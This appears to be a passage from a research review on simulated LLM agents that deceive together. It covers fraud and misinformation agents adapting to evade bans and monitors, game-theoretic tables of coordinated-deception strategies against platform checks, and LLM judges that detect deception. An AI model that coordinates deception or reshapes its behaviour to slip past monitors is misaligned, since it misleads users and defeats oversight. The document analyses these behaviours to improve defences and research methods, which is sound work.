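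The monitor found about three quarters of DeepSeek-V3's fraudsters and removed no honest users. Zero mistakes across ten runs with 100 honest users each is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%, which could mean 3,000 wrongful bans on a platform with a million honest accounts. The researchers set the monitor to act only at high confidence, which reduces this risk but lets through fraudsters who post mostly harmless material.

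In the earlier study, by contrast, warnings worked better than bans, and bans worked better than advising users to check their sources. These were the perfectly accurate warnings described earlier, and their wording probably helped too. Ren and colleagues measured success by counting likes, shares and comments, and their label said that the platform advised against all three. Language models are trained to follow instructions, so the simulated users may have obeyed the label without changing their minds about the post.

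The accuracy figures for the ban also make it look more effective than it was. A detector based on GPT-4 was 94.7% accurate at its second check and 91.3% at its tenth. But 90% of the agents were honest at the start, so a detector that cleared everyone would have been about 90% accurate then. The share of malicious agents that the GPT-4 detector caught is more informative, and it fell over time.

In both studies, the malicious agents changed their behaviour in response to moderation. After the warnings appeared, they wrote more new posts and chose their words more carefully. After bans, the remaining agents tried to look more like ordinary users. In the fraud study, the share of fraudsters that the monitor could detect fell from about 90% to 75% over five rounds of removals.

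After a ban, a prompt told the misinformation agents to avoid the behaviour that had exposed their partners, so they were instructed to adapt, although they chose the particular changes themselves. Their response to warnings was less scripted, since the prompt only asked them to review how well their actions had worked. Some of the fall in detection may have occurred because the monitor removed the most obvious fraudsters first, leaving those who were harder to find even if they didn't change. A run in which the survivors learn nothing about the bans would show how large this effect is.

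### Fake accounts that follow fixed rules

An older simulation shows how much harm fake accounts can do without any ability to plan or talk. Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019), in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, modelled a social network in which every account follows the same simple rule. At each step, an account either posts something new or re-shares an item from its feed, which has a limited length. The more appealing an item is, the more likely the account is to choose it:

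P(re-share item *i*) = *fᵢ* / (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *fₙ*)

Here *f* is an item's appeal and *n* is the number of items in the feed. For posts by real users, appeal equals quality. Posts by fake accounts have zero quality but can be as appealing as real users' posts, or more so. The deception is therefore an assumption of the model, which is used to study how far the zero-quality posts spread.

Suppose a feed contains ten items, each with an appeal of 0.5, and one of them is fake. The user has a 10% chance of re-sharing the fake. If the deceivers double its appeal, the chance rises to 18%. If they instead fill five of the ten places with fakes that each have an appeal of 0.5, the chance of re-sharing a fake rises to 50%. Deceivers can therefore gain more by getting more fakes into feeds than by making each one more appealing.

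The full simulations led to the same conclusion. The quality of what users shared dropped sharply once each user followed about 1% of the fake accounts, or ten out of a thousand. Beyond that point, making the fake posts more appealing made little difference. Lou and colleagues also found that targeting users with many followers did slightly more harm than random targeting when there were few links to fake accounts, but less when there were many. Popular users' feeds filled with bad material, while less popular users saw less of it.

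*Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses a later version of the model, with a network taken from real data. It shows that very popular accounts make a community more vulnerable. This is consistent with the earlier result about targeting, because a popular account can spread bad material however that material reaches it. Menczer, who worked on both versions, wrote in Salon in 2026 that infiltration (getting real users to follow fake accounts) was by far the most effective tactic his team simulated.

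These models can't show how agents develop a joint story, respond to a sceptical user or adapt to a ban. However, they let a researcher vary one quantity at a time and repeat the simulation with little computation. Lou and colleagues averaged over 20 runs at many different levels of infiltration, so their evidence for a threshold is much stronger than the evidence for a "phase transition" among LLM agents. The threshold applies to the links between fake accounts and users rather than to the number of fake accounts, and its exact value depends on the model's rules.

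The experiments with LLM agents assume that malicious agents start with access to ordinary users and don't have to earn it. Both studies by Ren and colleagues linked accounts at random with a probability of 10%, so ordinary users had links to about a tenth of the malicious accounts before the deception began. In Lou and colleagues' model, that would be ten times the level at which quality collapses. Menczer argues that AI agents could win followers by talking to people about their interests, such as sport or the news. Researchers could test this by giving the malicious agents no followers at the start and counting how many ordinary agents choose to follow them.

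## Estimating a game from simulation runs

The simulations of influence campaigns and fraud rings each varied one side and held the other fixed. Ren and colleagues tried several defences against fraudsters organised in one way, while Orlando and colleagues tried three ways of organising a campaign on a platform with no defences. In practice, an operator who saw accounts disappearing would reorganise the rest, and the platform would then change its checks. Researchers can work out where this contest leads by measuring how each way of organising does against each defence, then analysing the table of results as a game.

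### Where the payoffs come from

In the restaurant and common-fund experiments, the environment was itself the game, and the researchers set the payoffs before any agent acted. Other researchers compare agents' behavior with an equilibrium. *Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026) sets equilibrium targets for language models in a suite of small games, including one in which an inspector decides whether to check and another player decides whether to cheat. Suppose the inspector loses 1 point by checking and 10 points if cheating goes unnoticed, while the other player gains 1 point by cheating unchecked and loses 4 points if caught. In equilibrium, the inspector checks 20% of the time and the other player cheats 10% of the time, so a model that cheats half the time is far from the target. Researchers can calculate this target only because the game's payoffs are specified.

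Nobody can write down in advance what a fraud ring will earn on a simulated social network. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey two decades of work on estimating such payoffs from a simulator. The method runs in a loop:

1. Choose a few strategies for each side.
2. Simulate every pairing many times.
3. Average the results of each pairing and enter them in a table.
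4. Solve the table for an equilibrium.
5. Search for a strategy outside the table that would do better against the equilibrium. If one turns up, add it and return to step 2.

### A group and a platform

Suppose that an operator runs a group of fake accounts. They can coordinate openly, by reposting a few carefully worded posts in large numbers, or disperse, with each account writing its own version and avoiding the others. The platform can check content, looking for false claims in each post, or check networks, looking for accounts that act together. These invented figures give the percentage of ordinary users that the group deceives:

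| | Platform checks content | Platform checks networks |
|---|---|---|
| **Group coordinates openly** | 20 | 4 |
| **Group disperses** | 8 | 12 |

No cell is an equilibrium. If the platform always checks content, the group coordinates openly. The platform then does better to check networks, so the group disperses, and the platform goes back to checking content. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable. If the platform checks content with probability *q*, it should choose *q* so that the group gains nothing by preferring one strategy:

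20*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 8*q* + 12(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 0.4

Likewise, the group should coordinate openly with a probability *p* that leaves the platform indifferent between its two checks:

20*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 12(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.2

The group then deceives 10.4% of users on average. It would deceive 12% if the platform always checked networks and 20% if the platform always checked content.

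The group counts as one player here because one operator controls all its accounts. If the accounts had different owners, the analyst would have to treat each as a player, which would make the table much larger. Ten interchangeable members with three options each can form 66 combinations, and the analyst would have to simulate each against every defence.

### How far can a sampling error mislead?

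Every entry in the table is an average over a limited number of runs. Suppose open coordination usually fails completely against network checks, but in one run in ten it escapes detection and deceives 40% of users. The true average is 4%. A researcher who does only ten runs has about a one in four chance of seeing at least two escapes and recording an average of 8% or more.

If she records 10 instead of 4, the share of the time the platform should check content falls from 40% to 14%, but the expected harm rises only from 10.4% to 11.4%. Following this advice when the true entry is 4 does little damage. The group's best response is to disperse, which deceives 11.4% of users, one point more than necessary. The opposite mistake is worse. If the true entry is 10 and the platform believes it is 4, the group can coordinate openly and deceive 14% of users, when the right mixture would have held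 it to 11.4%.

*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proves that, with enough runs, equilibria of the simulated game are very likely to be approximate equilibria of the estimated game, and approximate equilibria of the estimated game are very likely to be approximate equilibria of the simulated game. In an approximate equilibrium, no player could gain much by switching strategies. Wellman and colleagues call this potential gain regret. The equilibrium mixtures of the two games may still differ, so a platform should trust an estimated game more for the level of harm than for the exact division of its checks.

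Hoeffding's inequality, the general bound that Areyan Viqueria and colleagues start from, requires about 6,300 runs per cell to guarantee with 95% confidence that all four averages are within 2 points of the truth. This is a worst case, and about 140 runs would usually be enough for the cell with the rare escapes. But even 40 runs per cell means 160 runs for this four-cell table. If each run took 50 hours, as in Orlando and colleagues' simulation, running them one after another would take about 11 months.

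### Searching for missing strategies

The figure of 10.4% also assumes that the group has only the two strategies in the table. Suppose somebody suggests that it should persuade real users to relay its claims, and new simulations show that this deceives 10% of users under content checks and 15% under network checks. Against the platform's mixture, relaying earns

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 15 = 13

which is 2.6 points more than before. The analyst therefore adds a row and solves the table again. The group now never disperses, since relaying works better against both defences. It coordinates openly 24% of the time and relays otherwise, the platform raises its content checks to 52%, and the harm rises to 12.4%. One missing strategy has changed the predicted harm more than the sampling error did.

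In a game like this one, where one side's gain is the other's loss, leaving one of the group's strategies out of the analysis can only make the predicted harm too low, and leaving out a defence can only make it too high. An evaluator who considers defences more thoroughly than attacks will therefore tend to underestimate the harm.

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) describes a systematic search called the double oracle. A program solves the small game, calculates each side's best response to the other's mixture, adds these responses to the table and repeats. If the best responses are exact, the process ends at an equilibrium of the full game. This guarantee is of limited use for groups of LLM agents, because nobody can search every possible set of instructions for the best one.

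Wellman and colleagues show how to estimate the payoff of a simpler strategy without simulating it. In their auction example, three bidders each bid 30%, 50% or 70% of what an item is worth to them. To estimate the payoff from bidding 40% against two bidders who bid 30%, they average the payoffs from bidding 30% and 50%. This gives 47.9, while the simulated value is 50.5. Instructions to an LLM agent don't fall on a numerical scale like this, so there is often no obvious way to estimate the result of an untested prompt from the results of similar ones.

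A language model could propose new strategies. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a model reads the rules of a game and the code of the opposing strategies, then writes a program to beat them. A researcher could use the same approach to improve a group's plan for deceiving users. If the model finds no better plan, one may still exist. The model may be unable to find it, or it may have learned in training to refuse requests to plan fraud. If it refuses, the search would miss some of the most harmful strategies.

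Language models can also set up the table badly. In *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems*, Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2026) had language models turn a description of farmers who share a river into games. The models often reduced the decision to "high" or "low" irrigation. Even when the prompt let the models pick any number of fields from 0 to 10, they never chose 0 as a "low" amount, so farmers with too little water kept planting and ran up debts. A model that reduced a group's options to "coordinate" and "don't coordinate" would similarly leave out dispersal and relaying.

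### Evolution without calculation

Neither operators nor platforms need to solve the table for its payoffs to influence them. Suppose that there are many groups and many platforms, and that newcomers copy whoever has done well. Under the replicator dynamics, the standard model of this process, a strategy's share of its population changes at the rate

share × (payoff − average payoff)

so a strategy spreads whenever it earns more than the average.

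If each population in the original table starts evenly split, open groups deceive 12% of users on average and dispersed groups 10%, so open coordination spreads. Platforms that check content suffer 14% harm and those that check networks 8%, so network checks also spread. Once fewer than 40% of platforms check content, groups do better by dispersing. Once fewer than 20% of groups coordinate openly, platforms do better by returning to content checks. The two populations circle the equilibrium without settling there, and harm averages 10.4% over a full cycle. A platform that introduced a new defence just as harm was about to fall anyway would overestimate the defence's effect.

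When a game has several equilibria, the outcome can depend on the starting population. In the game with two blender reviewers, a population drifts towards universal lying if more than two thirds of its members praise at the start (the threshold found earlier), and towards honesty if fewer do. If every starting share of praisers is equally likely, a third of populations end up lying. Most games are too complicated to solve this way, so *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) draws 1,000 random starting populations and counts how many end at each equilibrium.

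*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) gives an example using strategies that language models wrote for a repeated game about cooperation. With one set of prompts, populations using GPT-4o's strategies were at significant risk of becoming aggressive, particularly if most agents were aggressive at the start. This suggests that how common joint deception is when a market first opens to AI agents could matter a good deal.

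### What researchers have estimated so far

No study seems to have estimated a game over the strategies of a deceiving group of LLM agents. Researchers have applied these methods to deception by single agents and to groups that coordinate without deceiving anyone.

The closest case is *Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026), a study of phone scams. One agent plays a scammer who wants card details. The other pretends to be a victim to waste the scammer's time, and may give out invented details to keep the call going. Each has ten tactics, such as urgency or reassurance for the scammer and delay or counter-questions for the "victim". The study ran 100 dialogues with each of three models, averaged the scammer's score for each pair of tactics over all the turns in which they met, and solved the resulting table for its equilibrium. It then compared each model's play with the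 equilibrium. DeepSeek asked counter-questions in 70% of its turns as the victim, against 72% in the equilibrium, and the scammer won 41% of DeepSeek's games. Mixtral's play was further from its equilibrium, and the scammer won 88% of Mixtral's games.

Basta and colleagues conclude that agents closer to the equilibrium are better at wasting scammers' time, but three models are too few to establish this. The table is also doubtful. Each turn's score includes points for the card details the scammer has obtained so far, 1 if it has none and 4 if it has three of the four, regardless of what either side does in that turn. A tactic that a scammer uses mostly late in successful calls will therefore look effective even if it contributes nothing. Many of the hundred cells must also rest on very few turns. DeepSeek's scammer tried to build rapport in 1.8% of turns, and its victim used its rarest tactics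 in 0.1%. If the two chose independently, rapport-building and one of those rare tactics would be expected to coincide less than once in 4,200 turns.

Simulating complete calls would avoid the timing problem. The researcher would assign each side a plan for the whole call, such as "reassure first, then press for the card number", and score only the outcome. The table for the group and the platform works this way, since each entry is the result of a full campaign.

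*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) examines whether deceptive strategies would drive out cooperative ones. Language models wrote programs that could read one another's code. The researchers measured how the programs performed against each other, then applied the replicator dynamics, which change how common each strategy is but not the strategies themselves. In one game, agents that simply maximised their payoff, rather than deceptive ones, took over from most starting points. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), by contrast, bidding agents revised their own strategies between rounds, and deception emerged, intensified and then persisted under competition. In both studies, each agent deceives on its own behalf.

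Some of the best evidence on coordination comes from price-setting. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) estimates a payoff table for six kinds of LLM pricing agent, with 40 runs per pairing. Two of the six formed equilibria, and the paper concludes that collusion can persist among rational LLM-based agents, at least within the chosen set of strategies. One of the two could restore high prices after a long period of competition by repeatedly trying them, but only with certain partners. As in the earlier pricing experiments, collusion did not require deceiving the buyers.

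Other studies address neither deception nor secret coordination. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, estimates a game in which each strategy is a choice of language model to negotiate with. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) instead uses an equilibrium to guide what a model says in a dialogue. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses an agent's moves to infer which well-known rule it follows, such as copying the other player's last move. None of the rules it names would describe a group that divides up the work of a fraud.

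A defence can reduce harm without catching anyone if evading it makes the deception less effective. An example from before LLM agents is "spoofing", in which traders place orders they intend to cancel so that others misjudge demand. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), Wang and Wellman found in 2020 that a spoofer can adapt to evade a series of better detectors, but that its orders then mislead the market less. Dispersal in the invented table is similarly limited, since it deceives only 12% of users even when it faces the wrong check.

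A first payoff table for groups of LLM agents could use Orlando and colleagues' three ways of organising a campaign as rows, and Ren and colleagues' warnings, bans and shared alerts as columns. Each team has in effect filled in part of this table, but they used different simulators and measures of success, so their results can't be combined. The missing cells might be the most informative. For example, joint planning might win more re-shares than a common goal alone on an unprotected platform, but fewer on a platform that bans accounts for acting together.

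### Payoffs that the agents do not hold

The numbers in the table are payoffs for the operator and the platform. The LLM agents that carry out the campaign receive nothing, and may not act as though they valued its success. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) placed agents in two standard competition games, including one in which firms choose how much to produce. The agents tended to cooperate instead of playing the equilibrium, and often cited fairness in their written reasoning. Agents may also misread the payoffs. In a test in *Indirect tipping* (2026), three models always gave the right payoff for a pair of actions in a game described in their prompt, but a Llama model did so only 82% of the time.

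An estimated game can account for some of this, because the simulation records what the agents do. If they are too fair-minded or confused to run a campaign well, the harm in that row will be low. The operator is the player who has to respond to the payoffs, by picking a different row. The analysis goes wrong if the analyst treats the agents as players and predicts that they will switch to whatever has a higher payoff.

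This distinction matters for the study of farmers, which concludes that payoffs shape behaviour better than prompts do. Telling a language model to be altruistic didn't make farming sustainable, while adding a tax on water use to the payoffs did. But in the version with the tax, a standard program calculated the equilibrium and chose the farmers' actions. Such a program responds to a tax by design, so the comparison doesn't show that an LLM agent would respond to a fine for joint deception.

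The prediction can also depend on who is treated as a player. In *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026), two language models advise everyone in a population that plays a prisoner's dilemma, where each person gains by defecting. If one model advises a large enough share of people, its users do worse on average than its rival's. Its users mostly meet one another, so the model does better if at least some of them cooperate, and the rival's users can exploit those who do. An analysis that treated each person as a separate player would predict that everyone defects.

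The operator's and the platform's interests may not be exact opposites either. Suppose that content checks annoy honest users, and that the platform counts this as 2 points of harm. In the new equilibrium, the platform still checks content 40% of the time, because that keeps the group indifferent, but the group coordinates openly only 10% of the time instead of 20%. An observer who saw less open coordination might think the defence had improved, when the only change in the game was the harm from annoying honest users.

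### What an equilibrium of prompts means

If each strategy in the table is a prompt, the solution is an equilibrium of prompts. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) defines this equilibrium for an attacker and a defender who each have a fixed language model. Each player chooses a prompt, which their model turns into actions. The two prompts are in equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing only their own. If each player has a finite list of prompts and can choose among them at random, at least one equilibrium exists.

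This condition is weaker than an ordinary equilibrium because each side's behaviour only has to be the best of those its listed prompts can produce. The same model might do better by acting in a way that none of those prompts produces. Adding one sentence to a prompt creates a new strategy, and the equilibrium might not hold once that strategy is included. Updating the model could also change the result, even if the prompts stay the same.

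An operator also can't rely on agents to randomize accurately. If it wants its accounts to coordinate openly on one day in five, it would be safer to have ordinary software draw a random number each morning and use it to choose which of two prompts to send.

These rows still cover only instructed deception, because an operator who wants to mislead people writes the prompts. But researchers could use the same method to study emergent deception. The rows would be prompts that an honest company might write, such as "sell as much as you can" or "sell as much as you can and mention known faults", and the payoffs would be the company's profits. Researchers would separately record how often each prompt led several agents to mislead a customer together. If the most profitable prompt also led to joint deception most often, companies that kept the most profitable prompt would end up with deceptive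 agents without asking for them.

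## Whether results survive changes of prompt, model and judge

Other results from simulated societies may be as fragile as an equilibrium of prompts. A result is robust if it survives design changes that shouldn't matter, such as writing a persona as a list instead of a paragraph. Robustness differs from realism, which is how closely a simulation resembles the world. IO Factory's belief formula could give the same answer in every run and still not describe any real person. Agents can also write just like real people in a simulation whose outcome depends on how their prompts are laid out. It makes sense to check robustness first because researchers can do so without data from outside the simulation.

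### One persona in three formats

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of a game with the same payoffs as the earlier pricing example. Cooperating corresponds to keeping the price high, and defecting to undercutting. Each agent's persona described it as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. The team wrote this persona as a paragraph of prose, a bullet list and a table, and ran each version 30 times.

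With GPT-5.2, agents with the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents with the prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

A second study by the same team, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reports that GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with prose and 23.0% with the list. A researcher studying price-fixing would therefore have found almost perfect collusion with a prose prompt, but would have found that collusion mostly failed with a list.

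The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions in the second study, in percentage points. Differences in brackets were not statistically significant.

| What the researchers changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game (neutral, moral or about risk) | 19.3 | 3.3 | (9.0) | 8.8 |
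| Format of the record of past rounds | 6.2 | (2.7) | (13.8) | (1.0) |

DeepSeek's 7.7 points is higher than the 1 point in the earlier paper, perhaps because it is the largest gap between any two formats. Even so, the format of a persona appears to matter a lot for Claude and hardly at all for DeepSeek, so a researcher who tested only one of them would draw a conclusion that doesn't hold for the other.

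Switching from prose to the list usually changed cooperation more when a model played another LLM agent than when it played a simple program. Ye and colleagues had each model play four such programs. The switch changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against the programs and by 75 points against a copy of itself. Three of the four programs ignore what the agent does, so an early defection can't set off a chain of retaliation. The effect was also larger against another LLM agent for Claude and Gemini, but it was smaller for DeepSeek. Tests of one agent at a time may therefore miss much of a group's sensitivity to wording.

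The software could exaggerate the gap because it records a defection when it can't read an agent's answer after one retry. A format that produced more unreadable answers would therefore make agents look less cooperative. The software logs these failures, so other researchers can check how often they occurred.

### An echo chamber that depends on the network

In the May paper's other simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation interacted for 15 rounds. Each saw only its neighbours' posts and could post, repost, reply or do nothing. Ye and colleagues measured the share of interactions between agents on the same side.

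With GPT-5.2, this share was 46% when the starting network had few links between like-minded agents, and 54% in two networks with more of them. The conclusion that an echo chamber forms therefore depends on the network. This is acceptable because real networks also differ in this way, but researchers have to state which networks the claim covers. Changing which side held the best-connected positions moved the share between 69% and 76%, which affects the strength of the echo chamber but not whether one forms. Real societies have no equivalent to the layout of a persona, so a result that depends on it is an artefact.

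The team's two papers report conflicting results for some of the other settings. In the May paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the October paper, both results were the other way round. The May paper did not correct for the number of comparisons, so the effect of feed size may have been due to chance. The October paper compared runs that shared a random seed, which makes small differences easier to detect.

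The October study also compared personas written in prose with personas written in bullet points on this network. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of cases but the same target in only 55.1%. Counting only posts and replies would therefore have shown almost no effect of the format. The change in targets is a concern for the fraud experiments, which measured collusion by how many fraudsters contacted the same user.

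### Auditing a claim about joint deception

Ye and colleagues turn these lessons into an audit with three levels. The agent level covers the model, persona and memory; the interaction level covers who acts when and what they can do; and the system level covers the network, feed and population. The audit also lists prompt changes that leave the design the same, such as changes to the layout, wording and order of instructions.

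How much checking a result needs depends on what the researcher claims from it. If she only suggests a hypothesis, she should show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. To claim that she knows the cause, she has to vary everything else that might have produced the result. Claims that a policy would work need the most checking, because people may act on them.

Suppose that the claim is "agents that know their teammates spread a false story further than agents that share only a goal", as the campaign study with three runs per version suggested. This is a claim about a cause, so the audit has to be fairly demanding:

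| Choice | Versions to compare | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the goal | Two phrasings, each as prose and as a list | The advantage disappears in some versions |
| Teammate list | The real list, and a decoy list of ordinary users | The decoy works as well as the real list |
| Memory format | A transcript and a summary of the same events | The advantage appears with only one of them |
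| Model | Four model families | The advantage appears in only one or two |
| Network | Random links, clustered links, and a campaign that starts without followers | The advantage depends on one type of network |

If the advantage depends on the network or the model, the claim still holds in a narrower form, but if it depends on how the goal or the memory is laid out, it is an artefact. Failing the decoy list test would be the most damaging, because it would show that something other than helping one's teammates spreads the story.

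The audit should test the study's claim rather than every number in it. Suppose the teammate list raises the share of users who believe the story from 20% to 30% when the goal is in prose, and from 10% to 15% when it is in bullet points. The claim that the list increases belief by half survives because it is true in both formats, but the claim that 30% of users believed the story is true only for prose. Ye and colleagues recommend deciding what counts as survival before seeing the results. For example, the researcher might require that the advantage never fall below half its original size.

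The number of runs needed is a serious objection. With three conditions (no list, the real list and the decoy) and 30 runs of each version, testing every combination in the table takes 8,640 runs. Changing one choice at a time takes 900 but misses combined effects, such as a layout that matters only in some models. Ye and colleagues suggest starting with the choices closest to the claimed cause, which here would be the teammate list and the wording of the goal.

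### When a judge mistakes confusion for a lie

Results can also depend on the LLM judge that labels the messages. A judge may count a confused agent's false statements as deception. The risk is greater in studies of groups, because two copies of a model that misread the same document will give the same wrong account. A judge could easily mistake this for a story the agents had agreed on.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test that tries to rule out confusion as the cause of false claims. A customer-service agent has a business incentive to deny customers something they are owed, such as a refund. Before each conversation, the same model answers a neutral question about whether the customer is entitled to it, and the test scores only conversations where it answered correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made false claims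 in about 53% of conversations with the incentive, while no model did so in more than 2.1% without it. Confusion can therefore explain very little of the 53%.

However, the check covers only the entitlement. It doesn't establish what agents knew about the fees and deadlines they also invented. When the researchers counted only lies from conversations in which the agent never mentioned the option the customer was owed, the average rate fell from 21.9% to 14.7%. A study of groups could use a similar check by asking each agent privately what it believes before it speaks. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) takes another precaution by giving the judge a separate label for hallucinations and failures of ability.

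Even a judge that agrees well with people can be misleading when deception is rare. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tested an automatic monitor that caught 88.9% of the responses people considered deceptive and wrongly flagged 11.4% of the others. About two thirds of the sample was deceptive, so 94% of the flagged responses were deceptive. If only 50 of 1,000 messages were deceptive, a monitor with the same error rates would catch 44 of them and flag 108 honest messages, so only 29% of the flagged messages would be deceptive. A researcher who counted flagged messages would report a deception rate of 15% when the true rate was 5%.

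When four other models graded a sample of conversations from KnownLieBench, the deception rate shifted by 3 to 7 points on average and by up to 20 points in individual cases. As with the teammate list, the comparison between conditions was more robust than the rates themselves. With every judge, the deception rate was higher when agents were instructed to lie than when they had only an incentive.

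A comparison between two conditions is reliable only if the judge makes similar mistakes in both. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) found that language models rely too heavily on vagueness and hesitation as signs of lying. If planning together makes agents speak more cautiously, a judge with this bias would find more deception in the groups that plan, even if they were no less honest than the others.

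Human labels are also imperfect. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of a game with impostors, kappa was 0.79 between two people and 0.71 between people and the LLM judge. Two experts who labelled responses for *DECOR* (2026) reached 0.84 overall but only 0.55 for scenarios about education. Some checks also use very few labels. In *LH-Deception* (2025), a human expert disagreed with the judge on one label out of 16, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 30%.

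### What written reasoning can show

The dispute over whether agents premeditate their broken promises centers on what they write in private. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a model that acknowledged hiding information from a user and planned a cover story. In another case, the model's reasoning described the concealment as offering "a different perspective", so a judge looking for a stated plan to deceive would have missed it.

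The same reasoning can support both the conclusion that an agent was deceptive and the conclusion that it was not. In an example from *Trilemma* (2026), an agent acting for a woman called Carol reads a message in which she calls herself "substantially underprepared". The agent admits in its reasoning that describing her as strong would contradict this, but then concludes that "it's not a lie" and recommends her anyway. If a judge counts a statement as deceptive only when the agent believes it is false, the label depends on which part of the reasoning the judge gives more weight.

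The reasoning may also have had little effect on what the agent did. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls steps that justify an answer the model had already settled on "post-hoc reasoning", and *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) cites evidence that this also happens on realistic prompts. According to research reviewed in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), written reasoning influences the answer more when the problem is hard and when developers have trained the model specifically to reason. Choosing between the cheap and the expensive dish is easy, so a written plan for that choice may be weaker evidence of its cause than a written plan for a long fraud would be.

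Researchers can test whether an agent's plan influences what it says by changing the plan. They could replace a plan to lie with an honest one just before the agent speaks. If the agent lies as often as before, the plan wasn't the cause. In a group, they could remove only the sentence about a partner from the agent's plan and see whether the agent still supports the partner's story.

### Counting runs instead of messages

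Suppose that a researcher runs a campaign three times with a teammate list and three times without one. From each run, she samples 100 messages by ordinary users and counts how many repeat the false story:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the list | 80 | 20 | 70 | 170 of 300 |
| Without the list | 30 | 75 | 20 | 125 of 300 |

Users in the same run influence one another, so the story tends either to catch on or to die out, and each run counts as only one observation. Of the 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three, 16 produce a difference at least as large as the one she found. The p-value is therefore 0.80, and she has no evidence that the list made any difference. Treating all 600 messages as independent would wrongly suggest that a difference this large occurs by chance only about once in 4,000 experiments.

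A formula from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, shows how much information the messages contain. The number of messages has to be divided by

1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of messages per run and ρ measures how alike messages from the same run are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than messages from different runs, and 1 if they are identical. In the example, ρ is about 0.34, so 300 messages are worth about nine independent ones. Collecting more messages hardly helps, because three runs can never be worth more than 3/ρ, which is also about nine. Thirty runs could be worth almost 90.

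*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term "pseudoreplication" for the mistake of treating such responses as independent. The mistake is easy to overlook because, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, it shrinks the margin of error without changing the estimate.

A result's p-value can depend greatly on whether researchers count agents or runs as independent observations. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave groups of eight identical agents private briefings and had them discuss a budget for 30 rounds. The agents answered an unrelated personality questionnaire before and afterwards. In one scenario, their answers changed more than those of agents that had neither a briefing nor a discussion. The p-value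 for this difference was 0.002 when the researchers counted agents and 0.055 when they counted runs.

Agents that had the same briefings but spent the time writing alone changed about three quarters as much as agents that interacted, and the difference wasn't significant. This makes Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that interaction itself changes the agents less certain. The run is still the right unit of analysis, because the agents read one another's messages.

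More runs make an estimate more precise, but only for the prompt the researcher used. The 76-point gap comes from 30 runs of each format, so a researcher who tested only one format could have been very confident in a result that the other contradicts.

### Is sensitivity itself a finding?

Real companies and fraudsters also write their prompts in different ways, so one could argue that a result that changes with the prompt describes the world accurately. Whether this is a valid defense of a study depends on what the study claims.

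The argument works for claims about capability. A fraudster can try many prompts and keep the one that works best, so a single prompt that makes agents deceive together is enough to show a danger. The argument also works for a study designed to measure variation, which could collect prompts from people who deploy agents and report how the results differ across them.

If agents coordinate to deceive under one prompt layout but not under another with the same content, the researcher can't attribute the coordination to the incentives alone, since these were the same in both. She also can't estimate how common such coordination would be in practice from a few prompts she wrote herself. In the experiment with three formats, both players always had the same format, so the results don't show what would happen in a market where one company writes its agent's persona in prose and its rival uses a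 list.

A related objection is that all empirical methods are sensitive to the researcher's choices. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that other fields have developed routine checks for this sensitivity and that simulations with LLM agents need their own. Companies that test their agents before deployment need such checks too. For example, a company that tested its pricing agents with a persona in bullet points would have to test them again if it later rewrote the persona as prose.

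## Whether simulations predict real coordinated deception

A result can survive every change of prompt, model and judge and still be wrong about the world outside the simulation. It has external validity if it also holds there. In the study of financial fraud, DeepSeek-R1's fraudsters cheated 41% of the simulated users. Anyone who concludes from this that colluding agents threaten real people relies on four premises:

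1. The agents act as they would if somebody deployed them.
2. Simulated users respond to deception as people do.
3. The simulated platform works like a real one.
4. The outcome that the researchers measured is the harm that matters.

The effects of mistakes in these premises multiply. Suppose each mistake made an estimate of harm three times too high or too low. If all four erred in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of 81 (3⁴). If they were independent, some would cancel, but the estimate would still typically be off by a factor of about 9.

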